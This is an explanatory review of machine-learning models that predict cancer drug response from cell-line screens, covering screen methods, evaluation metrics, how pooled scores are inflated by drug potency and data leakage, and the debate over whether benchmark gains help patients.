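# Machine-learning drug-response prediction in cancer: whether gains on cell-line benchmarks carry over to treatment decisions

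## How drug-response models are built and how cancer treatment is chosen

Drug-response prediction uses machine-learning models to try to forecast how strongly a given drug will act on a given cancer. These models are programs that find patterns in past examples and apply them to new cases. Almost all the examples come from the laboratory. Researchers expose hundreds of cell lines (cancer cells descended from one patient's tumour and kept growing in the laboratory) to hundreds of drugs and measure how many cells survive. The model learns to link survival to each cell line's molecular profile, which includes its mutations and the activity of its genes.

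Two patients with the same type of cancer often respond differently to the same drug, and oncologists can seldom predict which one it will help. A model that could predict this from the tumour's molecular profile would spare some patients a toxic and useless treatment. Many groups have tried to build one. By August 2022, Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models*, had counted more than 60 papers that proposed one kind of model, deep neural networks. Researchers who propose a new model usually report that it scores better than earlier ones. There is disagreement among researchers about how much these higher scores would benefit patients.

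### How a drug screen works

The training data come from drug screens. One of the most widely used is Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer (GDSC), which the Wellcome Sanger Institute in England and Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston started together. GDSC's *Help and Documentation* describes the current procedure. Staff seed cells into plastic plates with 1,536 wells, at a density that keeps the cells multiplying until the end of the experiment. A day later, a machine adds the drug, usually at seven concentrations across a 1,000-fold range. The team chooses that range based partly on laboratory data on the drug's potency and partly on the levels the drug reaches in patients' blood.

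Staff then incubate the plates for 72 hours. They add a reagent that glows in proportion to the amount of ATP, the molecule that fuels living cells, so a brighter well holds more surviving cells. Control wells with cells and only the drug's solvent set the brightness for full survival, and wells without cells set it for none.

For each pairing of a cell line with a drug, this yields a handful of survival figures, one per dose. Analysts draw a smooth S-shaped curve through them. A common formula for it is

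S(c) = 1 / (1 + (c / IC50)^h)

where c is the dose, S(c) the fraction of cells that survive it, and h the steepness of the fall. When c equals the IC50, the fraction is exactly one half. The IC50 is therefore the dose that halves survival, and a low IC50 means that a little of the drug goes a long way. The GDSC team fits all its curves at once, letting the steepness vary only between cell lines, so that a noisy set of wells can borrow information from the rest.

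Many cell lines never lose half their cells at any dose in the experiment, so their IC50 is estimated by extending the dose-response curve past the highest dose tested. Sada Del Real, Swamy and colleagues (2026) consider such extrapolation unreliable in *Foundation models and deep learning for cancer drug response prediction*. A drug with a lower IC50 than another is also not necessarily the better one for a patient, since drugs differ in the levels they can safely reach in the body.

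The usual alternative is the dose-response area: the area under the survival curve, with dose on a logarithmic scale, divided by the width of the dose range. It amounts to the average survival across all doses. A value of 1 means that the drug did nothing and a value near 0 that it killed nearly everything at every dose. (Many authors abbreviate this area to "AUC", and do the same with AUROC, an unrelated score that comes up below.)

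The dose-response area depends on the dose range used to compute it. A curve with h = 1 and an IC50 of 1 micromolar has an area of about 0.67 between 100 picomolar and 100 micromolar, but about 0.74 between 1 nanomolar and 10 micromolar. Sada Del Real and colleagues point to this flaw in the data behind DrugCell, a well-known model, and propose using the wider range for every drug, as Partin and colleagues also do. However, that range is millionfold, while a GDSC plate covers only a 1,000-fold range of doses. As a result, much of the area comes from the fitted curve rather than from measured wells.

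### The main public screens

Large drug screens predate the current models. The US National Cancer Institute has tested more than 100,000 compounds on its NCI-60 panel, which has only 60 cell lines, too few for a model to learn much about how cancers differ. Most of the data for today's models comes from five later resources.

By its own count, GDSC holds 333,292 IC50 values in its older part and 243,466 in its newer one. The Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia (CCLE) tested far fewer drugs, but Barretina, Caponigro and colleagues also published molecular profiles of 947 cell lines in *The Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia enables predictive modelling of anticancer drug sensitivity* (2012). Those profiles have stayed important for longer than CCLE's drug data, and many models combine them with drug responses from GDSC.

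The Broad Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built the Cancer Therapeutics Response Portal (CTRP) and chose its 481 compounds to target as many different parts of the cell's machinery as possible. The biotechnology company Genentech ran the smallest of the five screens, gCSI.

PRISM, also from the Broad, tests many cell lines together in one well. Each line carries a short DNA barcode, and researchers count the barcodes afterwards to see which lines survived. Corsello, Nagari and colleagues, in *Discovering the anti-cancer potential of non-oncology drugs by systematic viability profiling*, used it to test 4,518 drugs, many of them medicines for other diseases, then retested 1,448 at eight doses. DepMap's *Announcing the 24Q2 Release* (2024) describes a later extension that added 1,522 compounds, tested on 906 cell lines at one dose over five days. Most PRISM compounds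 therefore have only one survival figure per cell line, not a dose-response curve.

| Screen | Drugs | Cell lines tested | Cell lines in the benchmark of Partin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDSC1 (2009–2015) | 403 | 970 | 546 |
| GDSC2 (since 2015) | 297 | 969 | 470 |
| CCLE | 24 | 479 | 411 |
| CTRP, second version | 481 | 860 | 720 |
| gCSI | 16 | 410 | 312 |
| PRISM, original screen | 4,518 | 578 | not included |

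The last column shows how much data can be removed before training. Partin and colleagues refitted every dose-response curve and discarded those that fit the measurements poorly. Sada Del Real and colleagues dropped cell lines with incomplete molecular data, which left 561 of GDSC1's 970. Two papers that both train on GDSC may therefore use rather different data.

The hundreds of thousands of IC50 values in GDSC1 come from 970 cell lines. When predicting how a new patient's cancer will behave, the number of different cancers matters more than the number of measurements. The Broad Institute has been widening its collection, which has over 2,000 cancer models, including organoids (small three-dimensional cultures), according to *Cancer Dependency Map Consortium launches Phase 3 to accelerate next-generation therapeutics*. Even so, GDSC and PRISM remain the foundational training data for drug-response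 models, according to *Integrating artificial intelligence across the cancer drug discovery pipeline*, and neither fully captures how patients respond.

### What a drug-response model takes in and gives out

Each training example pairs a cancer and a drug with a measured response. The cancer is represented as a long list of numbers. The gene-activity data in the benchmark of Partin and colleagues cover 30,805 genes in 1,007 cell lines, about thirty times as many genes as cell lines. With so few cancers relative to measurements, a model can easily learn coincidental patterns. Some models also use data on mutations, extra or missing copies of genes, or chemical marks on the DNA.

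Models that need the drug as an input describe its chemical structure as a string of letters, a network of atoms and bonds, or a "fingerprint" of ones and zeros that records which fragments the molecule contains. The output is a predicted IC50 (usually its logarithm), dose-response area, or label of "sensitive" or "resistant".

Whether a model needs the drug's structure depends on whether it covers one drug or many. A one-drug model takes in only the cancer's profile, so a laboratory interested in 200 drugs has to train 200 models, each on at most a thousand or so cell lines. TINDL, a neural network trained separately for each drug, works this way. A many-drug model takes in a cancer and a drug together and learns from all the pairs at once. It has far more examples, and what it learns from one drug may improve its predictions for a similar one, which is the main argument for pooling in *Drug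 response in the era of precision medicine*, a review of methods. It can also make predictions for a drug that no one has screened. Pooling makes the results harder to interpret, though, because the model has to learn both which drugs are potent in general and which cancers are unusually sensitive to each, and an oncologist considering one drug cares mostly about the second.

The models themselves fall into a few families:

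- Regression models multiply each molecular feature by a weight and add up the results, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
- Tree ensembles combine the answers of many small decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether a certain gene's activity exceeds some level.
- Neural networks pass the data through layers of simple calculations whose settings the training adjusts, and so can pick up interactions that a weighted sum misses.
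- Foundation models are very large neural networks that first learn from a huge general collection of data and then adapt to drug response with comparatively few examples.

Two foundation models show how different the last group can be. scFoundation was trained on the gene activity of more than 50 million single cells, and other models can use its condensed description of a cell as input. Google DeepMind's TxGemma is a language model that takes a text prompt with the drug's structure and the cell line's name and a short description of it, but no molecular measurements.

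### Three common scores

To judge a model, researchers hold back some of the measurements, have the model predict them and compare. Three scores recur throughout the literature.

R-squared compares a model's errors with the errors from predicting the average response every time. The squared errors are summed for each, the model's total is divided by the other total, and the result is subtracted from one. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

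The Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and true values follow a rising straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. It ignores scale, so a model whose predictions were all double the true values would have a Pearson correlation of 1 but could have a very poor R-squared. Many papers also report the Spearman correlation, which is the same calculation on ranks instead of values.

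AUROC, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen responder above a randomly chosen non-responder. Three responders and four non-responders make twelve pairs, and a model that scores the responder higher in nine of them has an AUROC of 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

A drug screen doesn't sort cell lines into responders and non-responders, so modellers have to choose cutoffs, for example by labelling the most sensitive quarter of cell lines "sensitive" and the least sensitive quarter "resistant". For patients, the categories usually come from scans. Trial doctors classify tumours as complete response, partial response, stable disease or progressive disease, and modellers commonly count the first two as a response. "Response" therefore means cell death in a screen but tumour shrinkage in a patient. Scores for these models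 also depend heavily on which predictions are pooled to calculate them, so a model with a high score can still be poor at distinguishing between patients.

### How oncologists choose treatment today

Choosing a cancer drug starts with a biopsy, which a pathologist examines to identify the type of tumour. Scans, and sometimes surgery, establish the tumour's stage, meaning how large it is and whether it has reached the lymph nodes or distant organs. Type and stage determine much of the treatment plan. Surgeons can often remove a small tumour that has not spread, whereas drugs are the main treatment once a cancer has reached other organs.

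Oncologists consult clinical guidelines, which panels of specialists write for bodies such as the National Comprehensive Cancer Network in the United States and the European Society for Medical Oncology. For each cancer type and stage, the guidelines list the treatments that trials support. Oncologists then narrow the list based on the patient's fitness, kidney and liver function, earlier treatments and wishes.

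In some cancers, a molecular test, or biomarker, also guides the choice of treatment. The classic example is chronic myeloid leukaemia, which is driven by BCR-ABL, a gene formed when two others fuse. In 2001, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved imatinib, a drug that blocks the fused gene's product. Goda and Abdel-Aziz (2025), in *Exploiting artificial intelligence in precision oncology*, trace how drugs against other targets followed, such as the growth-signal receptors HER2 in breast cancer and EGFR in lung cancer. The regulator often approves a companion diagnostic with the drug, a specific test that identifies the patients who should get it. Even in well-matched patients, cancers frequently resist these drugs from the start or become resistant later.

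Some tests combine several genes. Oncotype DX measures the activity of 21 genes in a breast tumour, and oncologists use the result to help decide whether to add chemotherapy to hormone treatment. But most chemotherapy drugs have no established test to predict whether they will work on a particular tumour, so oncologists choose them based on how groups of similar patients fared in trials.

If a patient has a rare cancer or has run out of standard options, their case may go to a molecular tumour board, where oncologists, pathologists, geneticists and data specialists study the tumour's DNA results and look for a suitable drug or clinical trial. Trials are needed to determine whether the board's advice helps patients live longer.

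### Where a model would fit, and how far off it is

A drug-response model would be used between the biopsy and the prescription. It could rank drugs for a tumour board that has found no mutation with a matching drug, or help an oncologist choose between two chemotherapy regimens that guidelines rate equally. The hospital would have to measure the tumour's molecular profile in the form the model expects, which is a practical obstacle. Sada Del Real and colleagues note that DNA results are easier to bring into clinical practice than gene activity, yet five of the seven models Partin and colleagues compared use gene activity as an input.

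Drug-response models are still research tools. The GDSC team describes its screens as a way to generate and test hypotheses, and calls further validation "essential" before anyone draws clinical conclusions. Sada Del Real and colleagues tabulate two dozen models and single out only a few, including MOLI, TINDL and DrugCell, whose developers tested them on anything other than cell lines. In breast cancer, where gene-activity tests are already routine, models that predict response to therapy are still under development, according to *Multi-Omics and Liquid Biopsy Integration for Precision Stratification of Breast Cancer*.

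For chemotherapy in general, use in routine care also "remains limited", according to *Artificial intelligence in oncology*. The review adds that most models lack prospective validation, a test in which predictions are made before patients' outcomes are known. Such studies are uncommon for any kind of AI in cancer medicine. Goda and Abdel-Aziz searched the US trial registry and found 397 trials of AI tools in oncology. More than half concerned diagnosis, and about 12% (roughly 48 trials) concerned the choice of treatment. That 12% covers all AI tools, not just drug-response models.

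## Four views on whether cell-line benchmarks matter for patients

Published scores on cell-line data keep improving, yet oncologists hardly use the models. Researchers disagree about why, and so about what to do next. Some think the biology that models learn from cell lines also holds in patients, and that the remaining work is to transfer it. Others think flawed tests produced much of the apparent progress. A third group would rather work with patients' own cells or records. Many clinicians ask only whether patients do better when doctors use a model, regardless of how it was trained.

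### Cell lines as a starting point

The case for cell lines starts with the shortage of patient data. A model needs many cancers with both a molecular profile and a recorded response to the drug, and few patients have both. Collecting such data from patients is slow, expensive and subject to regulation. Cell lines are therefore "indispensable preclinical proxies", in the words of *Fast-adapting graph neural network with prior knowledge for drug response prediction*.

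Optimists add that some causes of drug resistance work the same way in a dish and in a body. The gene ABCB1, for example, codes for a pump that expels many drugs from cells. If the pump protects a cell line, it may well protect a tumour too. The general strategy is transfer learning, in which researchers train a model on a task with plentiful data, then use it as the starting point for a related task with little. *Computational estimation of quality and clinical relevance of cancer cell lines* states the underlying assumption that a feature that predicts response in one setting can help in a different but similar one.

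Sinha, Vegesna and colleagues applied this strategy in *PERCEPTION predicts patient response and resistance to treatment using single-cell transcriptomics* (2024). They trained a model for each drug on the average gene activity of whole cell lines, then tuned it with measurements from single cells of those lines. PERCEPTION sorts a patient's tumour cells into groups with similar gene activity and predicts how well the drug will kill each group. It bases the patient's forecast on the most resistant group, because the cells that survive treatment are likely to determine the outcome. The team used patients' responses only to choose this last rule, in one group of people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Sinha expects the forecasts to improve as data accumulate, and says in Medical Xpress' *AI tool predicts responses to cancer therapy using information from each cell* (2024) that their quality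 "rises with the quality and quantity of the data".

Few-shot learning goes further by also training the model on a handful of patients or patient-derived samples. *Few-shot learning creates predictive models of drug response* (2021) describes a neural network that trains on cell lines and then adjusts to a new setting with a few extra examples. Trey Ideker of the University of California San Diego and his colleagues call this a bridge from "n-of-many" (large screens) to "n-of-one" (the individual patient).

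Jimenez Cortes, Lalanda and Vega (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Adaptation of Drug-Response Models to Patient Tumors under Strong Biological Domain*, train their model in three stages. It first learns to compress molecular profiles and drug structures without any response data, then learns from cell-line responses, and finally from a small number of patients. They want to find out how few patients' results a model needs, and although they belong to this camp, they explicitly do not aim for a better score on cell lines.

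Larger models have raised hopes further. Sada Del Real and colleagues expect foundation models to work even when there is little data on a particular drug. On 1 December 2026 Google DeepMind announced CellGemma, which predicts how a specific cell will react to a drug, an immune signal or a genetic change. *Google DeepMind's CellGemma Predicts How Cells React to Drugs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's predictions helped engineered immune cells destroy resistant thyroid cancer cells. That was a laboratory experiment and did not involve choosing a patient's treatment.

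Some model builders doubt that scale is enough. *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Models for Predicting Cancer Outcomes* treats as an open question whether pretraining on single-cell data helps predict patient outcomes. *Predicting Therapeutic Outcome via Aligning Patient-Specific Knowledge Graph and Gene-Level Perturbation Representations* (2026) argues that models have had limited success in patients because they learn a fixed link between a cancer's profile and its response. It proposes modeling how the drug changes gene activity in the context of each patient's own gene regulation.

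### Better tests before better models

Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026), in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, argue that the high correlations in the literature are "inflated due to flawed evaluation". They partly blame how researchers split the data. A model meant for new patients should be tested on cell lines it has never seen. Many studies instead split the pairs of cell lines and drugs at random, so the same cell line appears in both training and testing. For a model meant for new patients, this is data leakage, because information about the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its score.

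A model can also score well just by memorising each drug's average potency. Because each screen covers few different cancers, Bernett and colleagues also expect complex neural networks to overfit, or learn coincidental patterns. Statistical tests that treat every measurement as independent can make a trivial difference between two models look significant.

Comparisons between models can mislead as well. Developers may tune their own model more carefully than the older one they compare it with. They also seldom run ablation studies, in which they scramble or remove one input at a time to see whether it contributes. Without these studies, they may credit an improvement to a new component that did nothing.

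Bernett and colleagues want shared, standardised tests like those that drove progress in image recognition and protein-structure prediction, so they built DrEval, an open testing pipeline. They don't think better modelling alone can solve the problem, and call for larger screens that follow common procedures. Adam, Rampášek and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning approaches to drug response prediction*, had already blamed both limited data and weak algorithms. For drugs a model has never seen, the title of *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* (2026) attributes the limit on prediction to the training data.

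Optimists can fairly reply that DrEval does not yet offer a framework for transfer learning from cell lines to patients, as Bernett and colleagues acknowledge. A poor result on patient data in DrEval shows that a model's predictions don't carry over directly, but it leaves open whether further training on a few patients' results would fix them.

### Patients' own cells and records

Other researchers object to the cell lines themselves. Zhu, Marlor and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDO Drug Screening Data for Evaluating and Training AI Drug Response Prediction* that long-term growth in flat layers can change the cells' molecular make-up and does not preserve a tumour's mix of cells or three-dimensional structure.

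One alternative is functional precision medicine, which tests drugs on a patient's own cancer cells to see which ones work. According to *Therapeutic biomarkers in acute myeloid leukemia*, its supporters think cells are too complex to predict their response reliably from a list of mutations, so they prefer to measure it. *Functional precision medicine in leukemias* adds that molecular profiling alone often fails to predict how leukaemias respond. The idea is more than four decades old. *Standardized assays to monitor drug sensitivity in hematologic cancers* recounts that critics thought the early tests were premature for the clinic, but that better cell culture and a wider choice of drugs have since revived interest, and the field now has its own society.

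Testing every drug on every patient's cells would cost too much, and a biopsy often yields too little tissue. In *Establishing predictive machine learning models for drug responses in patient derived cell*, Abdel-Rehim, Orhobor and colleagues (2025) therefore use machine learning to predict the responses that haven't been measured. A laboratory tests a small panel of drugs on the new patient's cells. The model compares the results with those of earlier samples, which were tested against a much larger set of drugs, and predicts how the new cells would respond to the rest. The laboratory then tests the most promising candidates. The model uses the cells' responses to the panel instead of a molecular profile.

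Their evidence depends more on cell lines than they suggest. Three of the four datasets are the ordinary GDSC and PRISM screens, whose cell lines the team describes as "patient-derived". The fourth, which is small, comes from fresh tumour samples. The team also calls the relationship between laboratory and clinical responses a central and unsolved problem. Drugs that work through the immune system are hard to assess this way, because they may do little to cancer cells grown on their own.

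Another option is to train models on patients' tumours and records. Ideker's group trained MutationProjector on the DNA of tens of thousands of tumours, then tested its predictions in separate groups of patients. Hospitals already sequence many tumours, but genetics currently matches only about 8% of cases to an approved therapy, according to UC San Diego's *AI Model Links Tumor Mutations to Treatment Response*. Ideker hopes that models of this kind will extend the value of sequencing "beyond a handful of well-known genes". The group tested the model on chemotherapy and also on immunotherapy, for which cell-line screens are of little use. The drawback is that few tumour sequences come with well-recorded treatment responses, which is why other researchers turned to cell lines.

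### Patients' outcomes as the test

For clinicians, accuracy in the laboratory or on old records is only a first step. At the 2026 World Conference on Lung Cancer, Mihaela Aldea, an oncologist at the Gustave Roussy cancer centre in France, said she wants a predictive marker to be validated, ideally, in a randomised trial with at least two treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026).

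Her reason is the difference between prognostic and predictive markers. A prognostic marker forecasts how a patient will fare whatever the treatment, while a predictive one identifies who benefits from one treatment over another. If patients whom a model labels "sensitive" to a drug live longer on it, they may simply have slow-growing cancers and would have lived longer on any drug. A trial that randomly assigns patients to that drug or another can test this by showing whether the drug's advantage is larger in patients labeled sensitive than in the rest. Statisticians call such a difference a treatment–biomarker interaction.

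Aldea's example is software that measures the protein TROP2 in tumour samples, rather than a drug-response model. It identifies lung cancer patients who would benefit from the drug datopotamab deruxtecan. In a randomised comparison with the chemotherapy docetaxel, patients with the marker did better on the new drug. Aldea accepted the marker as predictive but noted that no one had yet published a prospective validation. No AI tool has approval to decide how to treat lung cancer.

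By this standard, a model trained on cell lines could qualify for clinical use, while one trained on thousands of patients might not. Aldea still gives some weight to a model's origin, because she wants each patient to resemble the population used to develop the test. A model built only on cell lines has no such population, so its developers would have to test it in patients.

### Where the views fit together

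Many of these researchers hold more than one of the views. Ideker works on both few-shot learning from cell lines and models of patients' tumours. He told a 2022 meeting that deep learning was being kept out of standard practice because it lacked transferability and interpretability, according to AACR Meeting News' *Machine learning models can provide new insights into research data*. Sada Del Real and colleagues promote foundation models, criticise random splits, and would "ideally" train on data from living patients if there were enough.

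Zhu and colleagues combine the approaches. They grew organoids from patients' tumours, tested drugs on them, and used the results both to evaluate cell-line models and to retrain them. *A Pan-Cancer Ex Vivo Drug Screen Atlas for Functional Precision Oncology* describes a foundation model that is trained on drug tests of patients' cells and predicts many responses from a few measured ones. Napoli, Figg and Chau (2022), in *Functional Drug Screening in the Era of Precision Medicine*, call such tests a "necessary complement" to genetics.

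There is also wide agreement that good predictions would not be enough to guide treatment. Bernett and colleagues concede that accurate forecasts of cell survival "would not directly translate into valid treatment recommendations". Among the more optimistic papers, *TRACER* describes a method for matching cell lines to patients' tumours and presents its predictions as hypotheses for clinical testing. *Biological Foundation Models for Complex Disease Research and Clinical Translation* predicts that foundation models will support treatment choice only "if validated prospectively".

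The main disagreement is over priorities. Money spent on a larger cell-line screen cannot also pay for organoids or a trial, and researchers have to decide whether a better benchmark score justifies the next step towards patients.

### The points in dispute

The disagreements come down to seven questions:

1. What does a high benchmark score measure? Optimists see learned biology in it, while critics of the tests see mostly the difference between strong and weak drugs.
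2. Do the reported gains survive stricter testing, with unseen cell lines, no data leakage and well-tuned simple rivals?
3. How far do patients' tumours differ from cell lines, and can computational methods correct for it? Supporters of patients' own cells doubt that a correction can restore what the cell lines have lost.
4. How well do models trained on cell lines predict the responses of actual patients, and how much do a few patients' results improve them?
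5. Does a correct prediction make a good treatment choice? A drug may kill a tumour's cells and still be too toxic, or no better than the usual treatment.
6. Do patients fare better when predictions or laboratory tests guide their treatment?
7. How much proof should regulators and guideline panels require before doctors use a model?

The cleanest test of the optimistic view would compare two models trained on the same few patients, only one of them pretrained on cell lines. If both predicted drug response equally well for several drugs and in several hospitals, the cell-line data would have added nothing useful, and optimists would have to reconsider.

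Critics of the benchmarks would accept a gain as progress in predicting cell-line responses if it held for individual drugs, on unseen cell lines from another laboratory's screen. The model would also have to beat a well-tuned simple model and a predictor that uses only average responses. Most papers claim more than progress on cell lines.

The extra laboratory work of testing patients' own cells would be hard to justify if a cell-line model predicted patients' responses as accurately in a head-to-head comparison. It would also be hard to justify if drugs that killed a patient's cells in the laboratory often failed in that patient. Those who prefer to train models on patients' records would have to reconsider if adding cell-line data made their models clearly better.

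Clinicians who share Aldea's view would want a randomised trial showing that patients live longer, or have fewer side effects, when doctors use the model than when they choose treatment as usual. A trial that found no benefit would count against the model, however accurate its predictions. These clinicians might trust benchmark scores if higher-scoring models repeatedly did better in trials, but several models would have to be tested in trials first.

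## What a high benchmark score measures

A high score on a drug screen mostly shows that a model can tell strong drugs from weak ones. It can do this without any information about the cancer, because the training data already contain each drug's average effect. When researchers report a correlation of about 0.9 between predicted and measured IC50 values, they have usually pooled all the drugs in one calculation. A model that ignores the cancer reaches about 0.85 on the same calculation, even though it would give every patient the same prediction for a given drug.

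### Why potency dominates the score

Drugs act at very different doses because some bind their targets more tightly, enter cells faster or attack a more vulnerable part of the cell. Most models predict the natural logarithm of the IC50 in micromolar, written ln IC50. In GDSC2, the newer part of GDSC, a drug's average ln IC50 ranges from −5.2 for the most potent drug to 10.3 for the weakest, according to *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*. That 15.5-unit gap is a five-million-fold difference in dose. For any one drug, cell lines typically lie only about 1.5 units from the drug's average, a factor of four or five.

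A small example shows what this does to a score. Suppose a laboratory tests two drugs on four cell lines and gets these values of ln IC50, where lower means more sensitive:

| | Cell line 1 | Cell line 2 | Cell line 3 | Cell line 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | −4 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Drug B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The eight values average 0, and the squared errors from predicting 0 every time add up to 76. A predictor that returns −3 for drug A and 3 for drug B, whatever the cell line, is off by 1 in four cases and exactly right in the other four. Its squared errors add up to 4, so its R-squared is 1 − 4/76, or about 0.95.

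A second predictor ranks the cell lines in reverse order for each drug. It predicts −2, −3, −3, −4 for drug A and 4, 3, 3, 2 for drug B. Four of these predictions are off by 2, so the squared errors add up to 16 and R-squared is 1 − 16/76, or about 0.79. The overall Pearson correlation is 0.89. If the four cell lines were patients, a doctor who gave drug A to the patient with the best predicted response would choose the one least likely to benefit.

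This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data vanishes or reverses within each group. Here the groups are the drugs, and the second predictor's correlation is 0.89 when the two drugs are pooled but −1 within each.

*Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* gives an approximate formula for the effect:

overall correlation ≈ w₁ × (correlation between the drugs' averages) + w₂ × (correlation within drugs)

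The weight w₁ grows with the spread of values between drugs, and w₂ with the spread within drugs. In the example, w₁ is 0.947 and w₂ is 0.053, so the second predictor scores 0.947 × 1 + 0.053 × (−1), the 0.89 above. In a real screen, almost all the weight also falls on the drugs' averages. A model can therefore get much better at ranking cell lines for a given drug while its overall score barely changes.

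### Taking the averages out

One remedy is to subtract each drug's average from the measured and predicted values before scoring. In the example, the measured values become −1, 0, 0, 1 for both drugs. The predictor that returns averages then predicts 0 everywhere and has an R-squared of 0. The R-squared of the predictor with the wrong order falls to 1 − 16/4, or −3. Another remedy is to compute the correlation separately for each drug and average the results, which gives the per-drug correlation.

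However, removing the drugs' averages still leaves a trap. Cell line 1 in the example is one unit more sensitive than average to drug A and also to drug B. Real screens contain many such cell lines, which die easily whatever the drug. Bernett and colleagues build this into their average-only baseline, which predicts

(cell line's average) + (drug's average) − (overall average)

For cell line 1 and drug A, the baseline predicts −1 + (−3) − 0 = −4, which is the measured value. It predicts all eight values correctly and has a per-drug correlation of 1, though it uses no molecular data.

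Turbine, a company that builds models of cancer cells, had this problem with some of its first models. Its staff had corrected for the drugs' averages and tested only on unseen drugs, and were delighted with the scores. Turbine's *So how do you benchmark biology?* calls the result "a mirage" because the models were exploiting the cell lines' general sensitivity. *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* reports that, on unseen drugs in GDSC2, using each cell line's average response to the other drugs as the prediction gives a per-drug correlation of 0.645. Per-drug correlation is therefore a demanding test only when the cell lines are new to the model.

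An oncologist choosing between drugs needs to know whether a particular cancer is unusually sensitive to a particular drug. This is the part of the response that remains after subtracting both averages, which Bernett and colleagues call the differential response. The example contains none of it, since each cell line deviates from the average by the same amount for both drugs.

*Pre-Training on In Vitro and Fine-Tuning on Patient-Derived Data* argues that precision medicine means ranking the available drugs for one new tumour, so it uses a different score, the correlation between predicted and measured responses across drugs within each cell line. The reasoning fits the doctor's task, but a list of drugs ordered by average potency, which is the same for every patient, already reaches a correlation of about 0.88. Oncologists can learn which drugs work best on average from trial results, so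 a model is useful only insofar as its ranking correctly differs from that list.

The choice of score also determines which models rank highest in a neighbouring field, predicting how a drug changes a cell's gene activity. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports that models making nearly the same prediction for every drug do well on some common scores, but rank at the bottom on a score that gives more weight to the genes a drug changes.

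### Four ways to split the data

Researchers also have to decide which measurements to hold back for testing. Each of the four usual choices simulates a different use of the model.

| Test | What the model has never seen | Use it imitates | Averages the baseline can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Some pairings of a cell line with a drug | Filling the gaps in an incomplete screen | Drug and cell line |
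| Unseen cell lines | Every measurement of the tested cell lines | Predicting for a new patient | Drug only |
| Unseen tissues | Every cell line from certain organs | Moving a drug to another type of cancer | Drug only |
| Unseen drugs | Every measurement of the tested drugs | Designing a new drug | Cell line only |

The random-pairs test is the easiest, because the model has usually been trained on both the cell line and the drug in other pairings. The documentation of DrEvalPy, the Python version of DrEval, calls it "the most uninformative one". It does match one clinical use, proposed by Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, in which a laboratory measures a few drugs on a patient's own cells and predicts the response to the rest. The test is fair there because the model already has data on that patient.

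Some researchers also use a fifth split, in which both the cell line and the drug are new. Few papers report results on it, and Codicè, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) write in *The specification game* that success on it has been almost impossible so far. They recommend scoring per drug when the cell lines are unseen, which shows whether the model can tell the new cell lines apart, and per cell line when the drugs are unseen, which shows whether it can tell the new drugs apart.

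### How to fool the usual evaluation

Codicè and colleagues wanted to find out how little a model needs to pass the usual tests. They compared two published neural networks, tCNN and GraphDRP, with their own, NxtDRP, on 172,114 IC50 values from GDSC covering 948 cell lines and 223 drugs. They repeated each comparison on 40 different data splits.

On random pairs, the networks reached an overall correlation of up to 0.93. NxtDRP did about as well without molecular data as with protein and gene-activity measurements, because the same cell line's responses to other drugs provided enough information.

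On unseen cell lines, NxtDRP without molecular data could not distinguish one line from another, yet its overall correlation was still 0.85. A dummy predictor that returned each drug's average from the training data scored the same. When correlation was calculated separately for each drug, both scored 0. Adding protein and gene-activity data raised NxtDRP's per-drug correlation from 0 to 0.33, so the model had learned something about cancers, but its overall correlation, the usual score, rose only from 0.85 to 0.87. That 0.87 was also about 3% better than tCNN and GraphDRP, which would look like steady progress in a table of results.

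On unseen drugs, a predictor can't use the drug's average response, but it can use the highest dose at which the laboratory tested the drug. Laboratories choose the dose range partly by potency, so this dose correlates with the IC50 at 0.66. A dummy predictor that returned only the highest dose had an overall correlation of 0.61, higher than any real model. Adding the highest dose to NxtDRP's inputs raised its score by two-thirds, to 0.60.

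The dose range has so much influence partly because most IC50 values in GDSC are extrapolated. By the team's count, 62% are higher than any dose the laboratory tested. In CCLE, survival never fell to half within the tested range in 55% of cases, and the dataset gives the highest tested dose as the IC50 for these. A predictor that returns the highest dose therefore matches the recorded IC50 in all of those cases.

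Codicè and colleagues recommend that modellers predict the dose-response area instead of the IC50, because calculating the area takes the tested range into account. This helps only in part, because the area itself depends on that range, as the earlier example showed. Scoring each drug separately is the more important correction, because drugs still differ more than cell lines do in all three screens the team examined.

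More than one group and more than one dataset support their finding. Turbine's *The EFFECT Benchmark Suite* (2023) had already warned that biases in the data easily make Pearson correlation misleading. *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* reports that predicting each drug's average response gives an overall correlation of 0.837 on GDSC2, and Bernett and colleagues got a similar result on CTRP.

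### What DrEval found

Bernett and colleagues built the corrections into DrEval and used it to test a range of models under the same conditions. They trained on the second version of CTRP, which has about 400,000 dose-response curves from 886 cell lines and 545 drugs. They refitted the curves from the raw measurements with a single program so that differences between the screens' fitting methods would not distort comparisons. They divided the data into ten parts, tested on each part in turn, and trained on the rest. Before each test, they tuned every model's settings, including the simple models', on a portion of the training data.

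Three published models took part:

- SRMF predicts missing responses from the similarities among cell lines and among drugs.
- SuperFELTR trains a separate neural network for each drug on several kinds of molecular data.
- DIPK is a large neural network that combines gene activity and the drug's structure with prior knowledge of how genes interact.

The team compared them with predictors that use only averages, with regression models and tree ensembles, and with several plain neural networks.

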